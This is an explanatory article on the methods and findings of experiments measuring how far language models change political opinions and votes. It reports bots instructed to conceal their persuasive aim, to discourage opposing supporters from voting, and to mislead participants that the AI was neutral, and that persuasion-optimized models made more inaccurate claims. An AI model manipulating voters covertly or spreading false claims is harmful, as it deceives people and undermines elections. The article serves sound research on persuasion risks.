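# Measuring how far language models persuade voters: experimental designs, outcome measures and their validity

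## How an experiment on political persuasion works

Large language models (LLMs) are AI systems that learn from very large amounts of text and can converse in writing on almost any subject, including politics. Researchers run experiments to find out whether such a conversation changes what people think about a policy or a candidate, or how they vote. According to *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), political campaigns and covert influence operations reportedly use AI to trade text messages with voters, and hundreds of millions of people talk to general-purpose chatbots every week, some of them about politics.

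Most of the evidence comes from survey experiments, in which researchers run a randomized experiment inside a questionnaire, usually online and with paid participants. Researchers use these experiments to estimate the persuasion effect, which is the average difference in some outcome between people randomly assigned to a persuasive message and those assigned to a comparison condition.

### One study from start to finish

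*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), for example, reports experiments on British politics with tens of thousands of people. The researchers recruited UK adults through Prolific, a website where people answer surveys for money. Each participant read some statements of political opinion and rated their agreement on a scale from 0 to 100. Participants were then randomly assigned either to talk to a model instructed to persuade them or to a control group that had no persuasive conversation. In the persuasion group, the model argued for a stance the researchers had chosen beforehand. The chat ran for two to ten turns. Participants could stop after two and still be paid, though the average chat lasted seven turns and nine minutes. Afterwards, everyone in both groups rated the same kind of statements again. The effect is the difference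 between the two groups' average agreement at the end.

Researchers use a control group to estimate what the treated participants would have thought if nobody had tried to persuade them. Control activities vary between studies. In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) showed most control participants a video unrelated to politics. Other teams use a control conversation, in which participants chat with a model about a non-political subject. This comparison is stricter because both groups chat with a model and only the content differs. With a video, the measured effect also includes any effect of chatting with an AI at all.

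### Why chance has to pick the groups

With enough participants, random assignment gives both groups roughly the same mix of ages, parties and temperaments, and of traits that nobody thought to measure. If a researcher instead compared chatbot users who had discussed an election with users who hadn't, the groups would differ from the start. People who bring up politics with a chatbot probably care more about politics, and some of them may be asking because they haven't made up their minds. Those differences could explain any gap in the groups' later opinions.

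A second shortcut, dropping the control group and measuring how much each person's answer changed, also fails because answers can change without persuasion. Thinking about a policy for ten minutes can soften a person's view. Participants may guess that the researchers want a change and report one (a demand effect). People who gave an extreme answer the first time also tend to give a less extreme one the second time (regression to the mean).

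A before-and-after change can be a badly misleading measure of a bot's effect. *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, by Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, reports experiments run during election campaigns in the United States, Canada and Poland, in which people rated how likely they were to vote from 0 to 100. In Canada, some supporters of Mark Carney talked with a bot that argued for him. Those who had started below 100 rose by 5.4 points on average, and those who had started at 100 fell by 1.2. These changes are weak evidence that the bot motivated hesitant supporters and discouraged committed ones. A person who starts at 100 cannot go up, which is how Lin and colleagues explain a similar drop in Poland, and part of the rise among the others may be a similar drift upward. The randomized comparison was between Carney supporters assigned to the pro-Carney bot and those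 assigned to a bot for his rival, Pierre Poilievre. It showed a difference of less than half a point, with a 95% confidence interval (roughly the range of effects that fit the data) from −1.7 to 2.7.

Randomization makes the groups in an experiment comparable, but dropout can bias the comparison. If a pushy chatbot drives away the participants who most dislike its message, those who remain will look more persuaded than the original group was. Hackenburg and colleagues lost between 1.7 and 3.5 percent of participants after assignment, with some signs that the loss differed between conditions. To check whether this affected their findings, they replaced each missing final answer with the same person's first answer, which assumes that the chat had no effect on anyone who left. Their main results held under this assumption.

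### The estimate, and how the first answer sharpens it

The basic estimate is one subtraction:

effect = average final answer of the treated group − average final answer of the control group

If the treated group ends at 58 and the control group at 50, the effect is 8 points. The difficulty is noise. People's politics differ enormously, far more than any ten-minute chat could change them, so two random groups will differ somewhat by luck alone. Researchers therefore usually fit a regression that takes account of where each person started:

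final answer = a + b × treated + c × first answer + error

Here "treated" is 1 for people who got the persuasive conversation and 0 for everyone else. The number c measures how closely final answers follow first answers, and b is the effect of the conversation. The regression compares people who gave the same first answer, which removes the large differences that existed before the study.

Adjusting for participants' first answers can make the estimate much more precise. In the American experiment, Lin and colleagues measured preference between Kamala Harris (0) and Donald Trump (100) among 2,306 people. People who talked with a pro-Trump bot ended 2.9 points closer to Trump than people who talked with a pro-Harris bot, with an interval from 2.0 to 3.7. The regression explained 94 percent of the variation in final answers, nearly all of it through the first answer. Because only 6 percent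 was left unexplained, the standard error (the usual measure of an estimate's uncertainty) was about a quarter of what it would otherwise have been. A study without the first answer would have needed roughly 37,000 people to be as precise. With the same 2,306, its interval would have run from roughly −0.6 to 6.3, so it could not have ruled out that the bots had no effect.

Adjustment also corrects for chance differences between the groups. The people assigned to the pro-Trump bot happened to start about 2 points closer to Harris than the rest. Gaps of that size are routine when opinions are this spread out, but comparing only the final answers would have put the effect at about 1 point instead of 2.9.

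Researchers have long worried that people who are asked the question twice might stick to their first answer out of consistency, which would hide part of the effect. In *Increasing Precision without Altering Treatment Effects* (also circulated as *Increasing Precision in Survey Experiments Without Introducing Bias*), Clifford, Sheagley and Piston (2021) compared designs with and without the first question in six studies. They found that including it made estimates much more precise and introduced little or no bias. *New Evidence and Design Considerations for Repeated Measure Experiments in Survey Research*, a re-test with 13,163 American adults, found consistently smaller effects when participants had answered beforehand, although the average reduction was small. For persuasion studies, the added precision seems worth this reduction, which if anything makes their estimates slightly too low.

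### Two bots against each other

The 2.9-point difference between Harris and Trump is between two treatment groups, with no control group in the comparison. One bot promoted Harris and the other promoted Trump. If the first moves people 1 point towards Harris and the second moves them 2 points towards Trump, the groups finish 3 points apart. A contrast between two opposed treatments adds their effects together, so it will look bigger than an effect measured against a neutral control, even when each bot is no more persuasive.

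Lin and colleagues used both kinds of comparison in a single study, on a Massachusetts ballot measure to legalize psychedelic drugs. They sorted people by their initial support:

| Starting view | Comparison | Difference in support (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Strongly against | Bot for "yes" against control bot | +14.8 |
| In between | Bot for "yes" against bot for "no" | 22.7 |
| Strongly in favor | Bot for "no" against control bot | −5.6 |

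The table can't show whether undecided people are the most persuadable, because the middle group had no control condition to separate the two bots' shares of the 22.7 points. If the two bots were equally strong in that group, each moved people by about 11 points, less than the "yes" bot moved its strong opponents. The other rows can't be used to estimate the split, because they describe different people.

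### From opinions to votes

Studies also differ in what they measure. The outcomes form a rough ladder, from the easiest to collect to the one that decides elections:

1. Policy attitude: how far a person agrees that, say, the minimum wage should rise.
2. Candidate preference, usually a rating from 0 to 100 that runs from full preference for one candidate to full preference for the other.
3. Stated vote choice: the candidate a person would vote for if the election took place today.
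4. Intention to turn out, often a self-rated chance of voting.
5. An observed action, such as signing a petition or giving money.
6. A recorded vote.

Outcomes closer to an actual vote are harder to measure, but researchers who measure a more distant outcome must assume how it relates to voting. A person can come to agree with a candidate's tax policy and still vote for the opponent, or switch candidates in a questionnaire and then stay home on election day. Outcomes can be ranked only roughly by how close they are to a vote, because whether people vote is a separate question from whom they choose. American election offices record who voted, but the ballot is secret, so researchers cannot look up which candidate a participant chose.

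The midpoint of the candidate scale is ambiguous. Alessandro Nai and Chiara Vargiu, who refereed the work of Lin and colleagues under its earlier title, *Persuading Voters using Human-AI Dialogues*, asked what a score of 50 means, since it could reflect equal liking for both candidates, equal dislike, or a lack of interest in either. Lin and colleagues replied that forcing a contrast gave the cleanest measure of the effect, and that they had also asked about vote choice. The vote-choice question did not force this contrast, because it offered a third-party candidate and several ways of not voting.

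Few studies measure effects on actual votes, partly for ethical reasons. Lin and colleagues told participants before election day what the chatbots had been doing, so that the experiment would not affect real votes. If this precaution succeeds, there is no effect on voting left to measure.

### Points, percentages and spread

Studies that measure the same kind of outcome can still report effects in different units. On a 0 to 100 scale, an effect of 4 means that the average answer moved 4 scale points. Many papers call these percentage points (pp), which can be confusing because the term also means a difference between two shares of people. If 46 percent of the treated group and 40 percent of the control group support a policy, the effect is 6 pp in this second sense.

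Researchers can convert answers on a scale into a yes-or-no outcome. Chen and colleagues asked for agreement on a five-point scale and then recoded each answer as support or no support. Across the models they tested, support for letting illegal immigrants pay in-state college tuition was about 20 percentage points higher than in the control group (an effect of 0.203). Recoding makes the effect easy to interpret but discards some of the change in opinion. It misses a participant who moves from strong opposition to indifference, yet counts a move from indifference to mild agreement as a full change from no support to support.

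Researchers compare effects measured on different scales by dividing each effect by the standard deviation (SD) of the answers, a measure of how spread out they are. Answers on the Harris–Trump scale had an SD of roughly 42 points because many people chose one end or the other. An effect of 2.9 points is therefore about 0.07 SD. On a scale with an SD of 20 points, the same 2.9 points would be about twice as large an effect.

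None of these units allows for how many people were available to be moved. Nobody can win over a person who already agrees. The persuasion rate corrects for this by dividing the effect by the share of people who would not have supported the position anyway, with the control group as the guide:

persuasion rate = (share in favor, treated − share in favor, control) ÷ (1 − share in favor, control)

If support is 46 percent in the treated group and 40 percent in the control group, the persuasion rate is 6 divided by 60, or 10 percent. If support were 86 percent against 80, the effect would still be 6 percentage points, but the persuasion rate would be 6 divided by 20, or 30 percent. If only some of the treated group saw the message, the effect also has to be divided by that share. The formula assumes that the message drives no existing supporters away. Chen and colleagues measured something close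 to a persuasion rate in their second experiment, where the bot always argued against the participant's own view. Everyone in that sample could still be persuaded, so the unadjusted effect is nearly a persuasion rate. For GPT-5, a model from OpenAI, it was about 16 percent.

### Ten voters

Converting scale points into votes is the most difficult step. In a hypothetical election, ten voters rate their preference between two candidates on a scale from 0 (full preference for Baker) to 100 (full preference for Adams). Those who score above 50 vote for Adams, and those who score below 50 vote for Baker. A bot argues for Adams, and the table shows two possible results.

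| Voter | Before | After, first case | After, second case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 12 | 2 |
| 2 | 5 | 15 | 5 |
| 3 | 10 | 20 | 10 |
| 4 | 20 | 30 | 20 |
| 5 | 40 | 40 | 60 |
| 6 | 45 | 45 | 65 |
| 7 | 70 | 70 | 70 |
| 8 | 85 | 85 | 85 |
| 9 | 95 | 95 | 95 |
| 10 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Average | 47.2 | 51.2 | 51.2 |
| Votes for Adams | 4 | 4 | 6 |

The average preference rises by 4 points in both cases. In the first, the bot softens the views of four firm Baker voters, but they still vote for Baker. Adams loses six to four, as before, even though the average preference is now above 50. In the second, the whole increase comes from two voters near the middle who switch to Adams, and Adams wins. The effect on votes is 0 pp in the first case and 20 pp in the second. The persuasion rates are 0 and 33 percent, since in the second case two of the six people who didn't already support Adams switched.

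A smaller average shift can also do more than a larger one. Moving voters 5 and 6 to 51 each takes a total of 17 points, an average shift of 1.7 across the ten voters, and changes the same two votes.

A referee for *Nature* raised this problem when reviewing *Persuading Voters using Human-AI Dialogues*, contrasting a move from 100 to 98 with one that crosses 50. Lin and colleagues agreed that the difference matters and answered with their results on stated vote choice. In the American experiment, the two measures gave similar results. The effect on the scale was 2.9 points, while the share who said they would vote for Harris differed by 3.1 percentage points between the two bots, and the share for Trump by 2.2. The match depended on where those voters stood on the scale, so a 3-point shift among other voters would not necessarily change 3 votes in 100.

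### How persuasive, and how often

Everything so far concerns people who had the conversation. A chatbot's effect on an election depends on both how persuasive a conversation is and how often people have one (exposure). Survey experiments are designed to measure persuasiveness, with exposure fixed because the researchers pay people to take part.

Ecological validity is how closely the conditions of a study match those in which the behavior occurs in life. One referee called the ecological validity of Lin and colleagues' study "questionable", and some details support that. Participants were on a survey website and expected to complete a task. The instructions described the AI as neutral and non-judgmental, although it was prompted to win them over to one candidate. A campaign's bot would get no such introduction, and a voter could close the window as soon as it tried to persuade them. Lin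 and colleagues themselves wrote that getting people to engage would be a major challenge, especially supporters of the other side, whose views had moved the most. Hackenburg and colleagues similarly questioned whether anyone would sit through long, fact-heavy political conversations outside a survey.

How much a message changes an election result depends heavily on how many voters it reaches. Suppose a conversation with a candidate's chatbot changes the votes of 3 in every 100 people who have it, and 2 percent of the electorate has it. The conversations would then change 6 votes per 10,000 voters, while a message one tenth as persuasive that reached half the electorate would change 15. The figure of 6 would be an overestimate if the people who choose to talk to the chatbot are mostly supporters who would vote for the candidate anyway.

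## Experiments on support for policies

Most experiments on AI persuasion concern policies rather than candidates. Participants rate a statement before and after reading a model's argument or discussing it with the model. One such statement is that Britain should cut its carbon emissions to zero by 2050 even if food, fuel and housing cost more. This design is practical because researchers don't have to wait for an election, they can draw on hundreds of policies, and opinions on many of those policies are held weakly enough for researchers to detect an effect. The main difficulty in using these experiments to learn about votes is also that the opinions are weakly held.

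### Single messages

In the early studies, participants read text written by a model and did not converse with it. *LLM-generated messages can persuade humans on policy issues* (Bai, Voelkel and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments from late 2022, in which 4,829 Americans each read one short text. Some read a message from GPT-3 or GPT-3.5, early OpenAI models, others read a message from a member of the public, and a control group read neutral text on an unrelated subject. The models' messages moved support by about 2 to 4 points on a 0 to 100 scale, for policies including a public smoking ban, a carbon tax and an assault weapons ban.

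Researchers next looked for what might make such messages more persuasive. Hackenburg and Margetts (2024), in *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models*, gave GPT-4 information about each reader so that it could tailor its argument. The tailored messages were not significantly more persuasive than generic ones. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of a log scaling law for political persuasion*, tested the effect of model size. They had 24 models write 720 messages on ten American issues and ran the experiment with 25,982 people. Larger models were more persuasive, but with sharply diminishing returns, and the largest barely beat models a tenth of their size. The larger models were better at fairly basic things, writing coherently and staying on topic. In the published version, *Scaling language model size yields diminishing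 returns for single-message political persuasion*, the researchers explain that they tested single messages because voters meet such messages in social media posts, advertisements and emails.

Since then, researchers have moved mostly to testing conversations, in which participants can reply to the model. The models are also far more capable, and some teams train them specifically to persuade. The humans they compete against are more skilled too. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* reports contests against world-champion debaters.

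### The "levers" experiments

The largest study of conversation is the British one used as an example earlier, which Hackenburg and colleagues published in *Science* in December 2025. Its three experiments ran from December 2024 to May 2025 and covered 19 models and 707 policy stances. In total, 42,357 people took part. The reported figure of 76,977 participants is higher because it counts people once for each experiment they joined.

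The researchers told each model to hide its goal from the user, and to make people who already agreed with the stance agree more. Most of the control group chatted with a model about harmless subjects such as dogs, office work or iPhones. In the persuasion group, the software randomly assigned several features of each conversation, including the model, any extra training, whether the model received personal data, and which of eight strategies it followed. This let the researchers estimate the effect of each feature separately.

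| Lever | Added effect (points) | Effect without it (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation instead of a 200-word static message, GPT-4o | +2.9 | 6.1 |
| The same, GPT-4.5 | +3.6 | 6.9 |
| Ten times as much computation in training | +1.6 | 10.6 |
| Picking the most persuasive reply, open models | +2.3 | 7.3 |
| Picking the most persuasive reply, commercial models | +0.6 | 9.8 |
| Personalization | +0.4 | 8.5 |
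| Information prompt instead of a basic prompt | +2.3 | 8.3 |

Persuasion rose by an estimated 1.6 points for each tenfold increase in computation, with an interval from 1.1 to 2.1. The smallest model, with half a billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), moved people by only 1.2 points, while one with 405 billion moved them by more than 8. Among commercial models, which developers train in different and undisclosed ways, the estimated increase was 0.3 points, with an interval from −1.2 to 1.9, too uncertain to show whether persuasion rose with computation. OpenAI's March 2025 version of GPT-4o moved people by 11.8 points, more than two models thought to be much larger, GPT-4.5 (10.5) and xAI's Grok-3 (9.0). In a direct comparison, it also beat the August 2024 version of GPT-4o by 3.5 points, and the researchers believe the two versions differed only in the later stages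 of training.

This study and the single-message study both found a roughly logarithmic relation between scale and persuasiveness, although this study's result on scale appears to reverse the other's. In a logarithmic relation, each equal gain in persuasiveness requires multiplying model size or computation by the same factor. At 1.6 points per tenfold increase, doubling the frontier figure of 10.6 points would take nearly seven tenfold increases, or several million times the computation. A fitted line is unreliable that far beyond the data, but it suggests that size alone won't produce a dramatically more persuasive model.

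**Further training.** Hackenburg and colleagues tried two methods. First, they trained open models further to imitate about 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations from the first experiment. This added 0.3 points, which could easily be chance. The second method worked much better. They trained a version of GPT-4o on 56,283 conversations to predict how far a person's opinion would move. At every turn of a new conversation, the persuading model drafted at least 12 replies, and the system sent the one with the highest predicted effect. This raised the persuasive effect of a small open model, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, from about 6 points to about 9, level with the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. A group that cannot afford a frontier model, or whose supplier forbids political persuasion, could therefore get similar results from a model it runs itself. Commercial models gained less,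 perhaps because their drafts are so similar that choosing the best one makes little difference.

Some models received the person's first rating and their written reasons for it, so that the arguments could be personalized. In the later experiments, they also received details such as age, education and party. No version of personalization added more than 1 point to the persuasive effect. This may be because people already reveal much about their views while arguing with a chatbot, so providing those views beforehand helps little.

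The information prompt told the model to lead with facts the user was unlikely to know, cite studies and avoid emotional appeals. It worked better than all seven alternatives. Simply telling the model to be as persuasive as it could worked better than two strategies with a good reputation among human campaigners: moral reframing (tying a policy to the listener's own values) and deep canvassing (drawing out the listener's views before arguing). The information prompt may not work best for every model, since Chen and colleagues found that a similar prompt made some models more persuasive and others less.

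Hackenburg and colleagues conclude that the models persuade through information. Across the eight strategies, each additional checkable claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. This evidence is weaker than the evidence for the prompt's effect, because the experiment randomized the prompt but not the number of claims. An authoritative tone, or anything else that changes with the prompt, could account for part of the association. The correlation between claims and persuasion across strategies was 0.77, with an interval from 0.09 to 0.99, which is compatible with almost any positive correlation.

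### The cost in accuracy

Persuasive models were also less accurate. The researchers used GPT-4o to extract 466,769 checkable claims from the conversations and a version with web search to rate the accuracy of each from 0 to 100. It rated 81 percent above 50, the study's threshold for counting a claim as accurate. With the information prompt, that share fell from 78 to 62 percent for the March 2025 version of GPT-4o, and from 82 to 72 percent for GPT-4.5 in the third experiment. The March version was more persuasive than the August one but about 12.5 points less accurate.

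Two professional fact-checkers rated a sample of 198 messages, and their scores agreed well with the automatic checker's (a correlation of 0.84). But all 198 messages came from the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. For the newer models, where accuracy fell furthest, the figures are reliable only if the automatic checker works equally well on kinds of claims that the professionals never saw.

The false claims do not appear to have caused the persuasion. After the researchers controlled for the total number of claims, conditions with more inaccurate claims were no more persuasive. Telling one model to invent facts did not significantly increase its effect either, but this was a weak test because the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points. The most likely explanation is that a model told to produce many facts runs out of accurate ones, and that participants,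 who had little chance to check, responded to false claims about as they did to true ones.

Finally, the researchers estimated how much someone could persuade people by combining the most effective features. They used a statistical model to predict which combinations would work best. In the 500 conversations with the highest predictions, the effect was 15.9 points, compared with 9.4 for the average conversation. Among people who were initially opposed, it was 26.1 points, compared with 15.2. The 500 conversations contained 22.5 checkable claims on average, and 30 percent of the claims were inaccurate.

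### A model as a consistent persuader

Political scientists have also used models to test general theories of persuasion. In *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025) compare a model to a very well-trained confederate, an experimenter's accomplice who plays a part in front of participants. Human accomplices are expensive, and they differ from one another. If one canvasser tells stories and another recites statistics, a difference in results may come from the canvassers. A fixed text avoids this, but the result may depend on its particular wording. A model can keep the tone and argument the same while wording each message anew for thousands of people.

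Argyle and colleagues checked that this had worked. They had GPT-4o summarize in one sentence the argument the model made to each participant, then mapped both the full texts and the summaries by similarity of meaning. The full texts clustered by strategy, while the summaries largely overlapped, so the strategies differed more in presentation than in substance. This consistency lasts only while the model stays the same. The two versions of GPT-4o in the *Science* study had the same name but differed by 3.5 points, so a team that repeats an experiment a year later may be using a different model.

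The two experiments took place in May 2024, one on immigration with 1,862 Americans and one on teachers' political views in the classroom with 1,819. GPT-4 always argued against the participant's own position. It did so in one of four ways:

- a generic message;
- a message that drew on the participant's background;
- a six-turn conversation in which it argued directly;
- a six-turn "motivational interview", in which it introduced no arguments and asked questions to help people find their own reasons to change.

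The control groups read or chatted about board games. The effects were about 2.5 to 4 points and did not clearly differ, except that the motivational interview tended to be weakest and had no detectable effect on immigration attitudes. The results supported neither of two predictions from theories of persuasion: that tailoring should help, and that people who engage actively with an argument should change their views more.

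This contradicts the *Science* study, where conversation beat a static message by about 3 points or more. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that the earlier work was smaller. Sample size can't fully explain the difference, because Argyle and colleagues calculate that they could have detected differences of about 1.5 points. The conversations also differed. Argyle and colleagues stopped theirs at six turns, so participants spent a few minutes at most, and they told the model to imitate how ordinary citizens try to persuade each other. The British conversations lasted nine minutes on average, and many were dense with facts. The difference in length is a plausible explanation for the conflicting results, but it remains a guess because neither team assigned length at random.

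### Which policies, and how many

The size of an effect depends on which policies the researchers pick. For part of their first experiment, Hackenburg and colleagues chose ten stances with moderate public support from opinion polls, because persuasion cannot raise support much for a policy that nearly everyone already favors. This choice makes effects easier to detect, but it also selects policies on which the public is divided or undecided, and opinions on those may be easier to change than opinions on the average policy.

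For the later experiments, the researchers assembled 697 stances, partly from the polling company YouGov's topics and partly from proposals by GPT-4o. They removed topics that named individual people, which excluded politicians. They describe the collection as politically balanced, although they classified 49 percent of the stances as on Labour's side and 31 percent as on the Conservatives'.

An average over 697 stances depends little on any one of them, whereas a 9-point shift in opinion on a single policy may occur because that policy is unusual. But the average gives almost no information about any single policy. The third experiment had 1,052 people in its control group, or one or two per stance, which is far too few to estimate a separate effect for each. The ten-stance part of the first experiment had nearly 600 people per stance.

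An average across policies can also hide small effects on the issues that matter most in an election. Suppose a model moves people by 12 points on obscure policies and by 3 on famous ones. If three-quarters of the policies are obscure, the average is almost 10. A gap of this kind is likely. In a commentary in *Science*, *Political persuasion by artificial intelligence*, Argyle writes that highly salient or moralized issues often resist change, while views on less prominent policies are probably more flexible. In her own team's experiments on two issues, GPT-4 was better at moving people with liberal views in a conservative direction on classroom politics than on immigration.

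On the other hand, a campaign can choose which policies to argue about, and it would look for those on which its arguments work best. The average effect across all policies underestimates the effect on those.

### Several questions, and room to move

For each stance, Hackenburg and colleagues used sliders from 0 to 100 to ask whether the person supported the policy, whether it would be a bad idea, and whether it would have good consequences. They reversed the "bad idea" score and averaged the three. The reversal guards against people simply becoming more agreeable after a pleasant chat. Someone who moves all three sliders up by 10 without changing their mind raises the average by only (10 − 10 + 10) ÷ 3, or 3.3 points.

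Averaging also reduces noise. The reliability of a measure is the share of the variation in answers that reflects real differences between people. If any two questions correlate at r, the average of k questions has this reliability:

reliability = k × r ÷ (1 + (k − 1) × r)

If the questions correlate with one another at 0.6, a single question has a reliability of 0.6 and three questions together have a reliability of 0.82. Random noise makes an effect measured in points less certain but doesn't bias it. It does shrink an effect measured in standard deviations, because noise widens the spread of answers. In this example, the same real change would look about 17 percent larger in standard deviations with three questions than with one.

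Asking three questions about a subject is a stricter test of whether someone's general outlook has changed than asking three questions about one proposal. For immigration, Argyle and colleagues asked about spending on border security, the number of immigrants, and visas that businesses sponsor. A statistical check measured how closely each answer followed a common underlying attitude, giving 0.5 for border spending, 0.91 for the number of immigrants and 0.75 for visas. Squaring the 0.5 gives 0.25, so only a quarter of the variation in answers on border spending reflected the shared attitude. A good argument about visas might change answers to the visa question a lot without affecting the other two, and the average would then show a small effect.

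The British average was 9.4 points, compared with 15.2 among people who started out opposed. The ceiling at 100 probably accounts for some of this gap, since opponents have more room to rise. If 40 percent of the sample had started out opposed, the other 60 percent would have moved by an average of about 5.5 points. Argyle and colleagues gave nobody an argument for a view they already held, so ceilings hardly affected their results. If they had included people who already agreed, their effects would probably have been smaller still.

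### Cutting a scale in two

Recoding a five-point scale as support or non-support captures only changes that cross the cutoff, so the measured effect depends on how many people start just below or above it. Suppose a chat moves 20 people in 100 up by one step. If the scale is rescaled to run from 0 to 100, the average rises by 5 points wherever those people started, but the share of supporters can rise by anything from 0 to 20 percentage points.

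With opinions spread in a bell curve, a small shift has roughly this effect:

change in share supporting ≈ (shift ÷ SD) × height of the standard bell curve at the cut

With an SD of 25 points and a shift of 5, support rises by about 8 percentage points if the cutoff for support is in the middle of the curve, where the height is 0.40. It rises by less than 3 percentage points if the cutoff is 1.5 SDs from the middle, where the height is 0.13. The same shift therefore produces a reported effect about three times as large in the first case.

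The roughly 20 percentage points that Chen and colleagues found for in-state tuition can't be compared directly with Hackenburg and colleagues' 9.4, because the first is a change in the share of people who support a single policy and the second is a movement along a scale, averaged over hundreds of policies. Splitting a scale into two categories also reduces precision. When opinions follow a bell curve and the shift is small, a study that splits the scale at the middle needs about 57 percent more participants to be as precise as one that keeps the full scale.

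### From a policy to a vote

Argyle and colleagues measured voting intention as well as policy attitudes. After the treatment, they asked participants how likely they would be to vote for a candidate who held the position that GPT-4 had argued for. The effect was about as large as the effect on policy attitudes. However, the candidate had no name, party or opponent, and only one known opinion, so the question was close to asking about the policy a second time. The researchers also call voting intention "an imperfect proxy for behavior".

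They also asked whether participants saw people on the other side of the issue as reasonable and worthy of respect. On immigration, participants moved closer to their opponents' position but did not think better of them. If dislike of the other party keeps a voter loyal, moderating that voter's view on border policy may not change their vote.

A conversation about a policy can change a vote between candidates only if the voter knows which candidate holds the position, cares about it enough for it to outweigh party and other considerations, and is close enough to undecided for it to change their choice. If, hypothetically, a 20-point change in support for a policy moved candidate preference by 1 point, a 10-point policy effect would move it by half a point. The true rate will differ between issues and voters, and neither of these two studies measured it. Some of the average British effect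 also came from people who already agreed with the policy and came to agree more strongly, which adds no supporters.

A referendum removes most of these steps because people vote on the policy itself. The vote is yes or no, so the share in favor is the natural outcome measure, and an experiment on that one question is more informative than an average over 700 others. The experiment still measures the effect of one side's argument alone, while voters in a referendum hear from both sides.

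## Experiments on candidates during real elections

Lin and colleagues had bots argue for candidates during the election campaigns, so they did not have to infer effects on candidate support from effects on policy views. Their study, published in *Nature* in December 2025, covers three national elections and one state referendum.

| Vote | Participants | When they took part | What the bots argued for |
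|---|---|---|---|
| US president | 2,306 | August 22 to September 5, 2024 | Kamala Harris or Donald Trump |
| Massachusetts Question 4, on psychedelic drugs | 501 | The week before the November 2024 vote | "Yes", "no", or a non-political subject |
| Canadian federal election | 1,530 | Before the election of April 2025 | Mark Carney (Liberal) or Pierre Poilievre (Conservative) |
| Polish president | 2,118 | Before the first round on May 18, 2025 | Rafał Trzaskowski (liberal) or Karol Nawrocki (conservative) |

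Before the chat, participants in the three candidate experiments placed themselves on the candidate preference scale, rated their chance of voting and stated their vote choice. They also chose the issue that mattered most to them and wrote a few lines about it. Half of the Americans chose a personal quality instead, such as integrity or competence. After three rounds of messages with a bot, which took about eight minutes, everyone answered the first three questions again.

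### Instructions to the bots

Each bot received the participant's answers and two goals. The first was to move the person towards its candidate, and the second concerned turnout. The American bots had to make their own candidate's supporters more likely to vote and the other candidate's supporters less likely. The prompt contained instructions to be subtle, respectful and fact-based, along with reasons for not voting: it takes time, a single vote won't change the result, abstaining can be a protest, and a person who feels conflicted or ill-informed may act more responsibly by staying home. For example, one bot made a case for Trump to a participant who cared about the Supreme Court, and also promised to explore "why your vote might not significantly impact the outcome".

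In *Persuading Voters using Human-AI Dialogues*, the bot urged Harris supporters both to prefer Trump and not to vote. Alessandro Nai and Chiara Vargiu, who refereed the paper, pointed out that this could produce a mixed message. The researchers had expected the combination to be as effective as possible, but they agreed and came to think it might have weakened the persuasion. In Canada and Poland, the bots still encouraged their own side to vote but did not discourage the other side.

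According to the study's supplement, the instructions told participants that the AI was neutral, and only the debriefing disclosed the persuasion. A summary by Nature Asia (2025) instead describes participants as aware that the AI would try to persuade them. The supplement is more reliable on this point because it documents the procedure.

### Candidate preference

The gap between the two bots was 2.9 points in the United States, 10.0 points in Canada (interval 7.5 to 12.6) and 9.9 points in Poland (interval 6.7 to 13.2).

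Some of the difference between countries arises because some American conversations were about the candidates' personal qualities, while all the Canadian and Polish ones were about policy. The American conversations about personal qualities produced a gap of only about 2 points, compared with about 3.8 for those about policy. The comparable figures are therefore 3.8 points in the United States and 10 in Canada and Poland. *Persuading Voters using Human-AI Dialogues* offers three possible explanations for the remaining difference: Americans had already heard a great deal about Trump, a two-party contest may leave less room for movement, and the American bots had the conflicting instructions. The experiments' design does not make it possible to distinguish between these explanations.

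The most quoted American result is a shift of 3.9 points, but press accounts disagree about which voters moved. Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters* reported that Harris voters moved almost 4 points towards Trump, and Trump voters about 2.3 points towards Harris. The regression in the supplement suggests the reverse. It estimates a gap between the bots of about 3.7 points for people one standard deviation to the Trump side of the average, and about 2.1 points for people equally far to the Harris side. The larger shift was therefore almost certainly among Trump supporters who heard the case for Harris. The difference between the two camps is uncertain, since its interval only just excludes zero.

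The figure could be a before-and-after change or the difference between the two bots' effects. For this group, the two should be nearly equal. The bot that argued for the candidate a person already favored had little effect, so almost all of the difference comes from the bot that argued for the other candidate.

The same reasoning explains why "10 points" can refer to two different effects in Canada and Poland. Science News reported that bots moved people by roughly 10 points toward the candidate they favored less. In the supplement, each baseline bot moved participants by only about 5 points on average, and the gap between opposing bots was about 10. These figures are consistent if bots move opponents by 10 points and supporters by almost nothing. In an evenly divided sample, each bot's average effect is then 5 points, and the two effects add up to a gap of 10.

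The Massachusetts experiment had smaller groups, with about 50 strong opponents talking to the "yes" bot and another 49 to a control bot that argued that cats are better than dogs. The effect among strong opponents was 14.8 points, with an interval from 6 to 24, so its direction is clear but its size is uncertain. Lin and colleagues also asked about related subjects. Strong opponents became about 17 points more favorable to legalizing psychedelics and about 8 points more favorable to legalizing drugs in general, but their views on cannabis showed no detectable change. If they had only been trying to be agreeable after a pleasant chat, they would probably have reported more favorable views on cannabis too.

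### Withholding facts or personalization

The Canadian and Polish experiments included versions of the bots that had to do without one ingredient. These are the gaps in candidate preference between the two opposing bots under each version, in points:

| Version of the prompt | Canada | Poland |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 10.0 | 9.9 |
| No facts or evidence | 4.2 | 2.2 |
| No personalization | not tested | 8.4 |
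| No advice on how to persuade | not tested | 8.1 |

Taking facts away from the bot reduced its effect by more than half in Canada and by more than three-quarters in Poland. This is stronger evidence than the link between claims and persuasion in the British policy experiments, because these experiments randomly assigned participants to a bot with or without facts.

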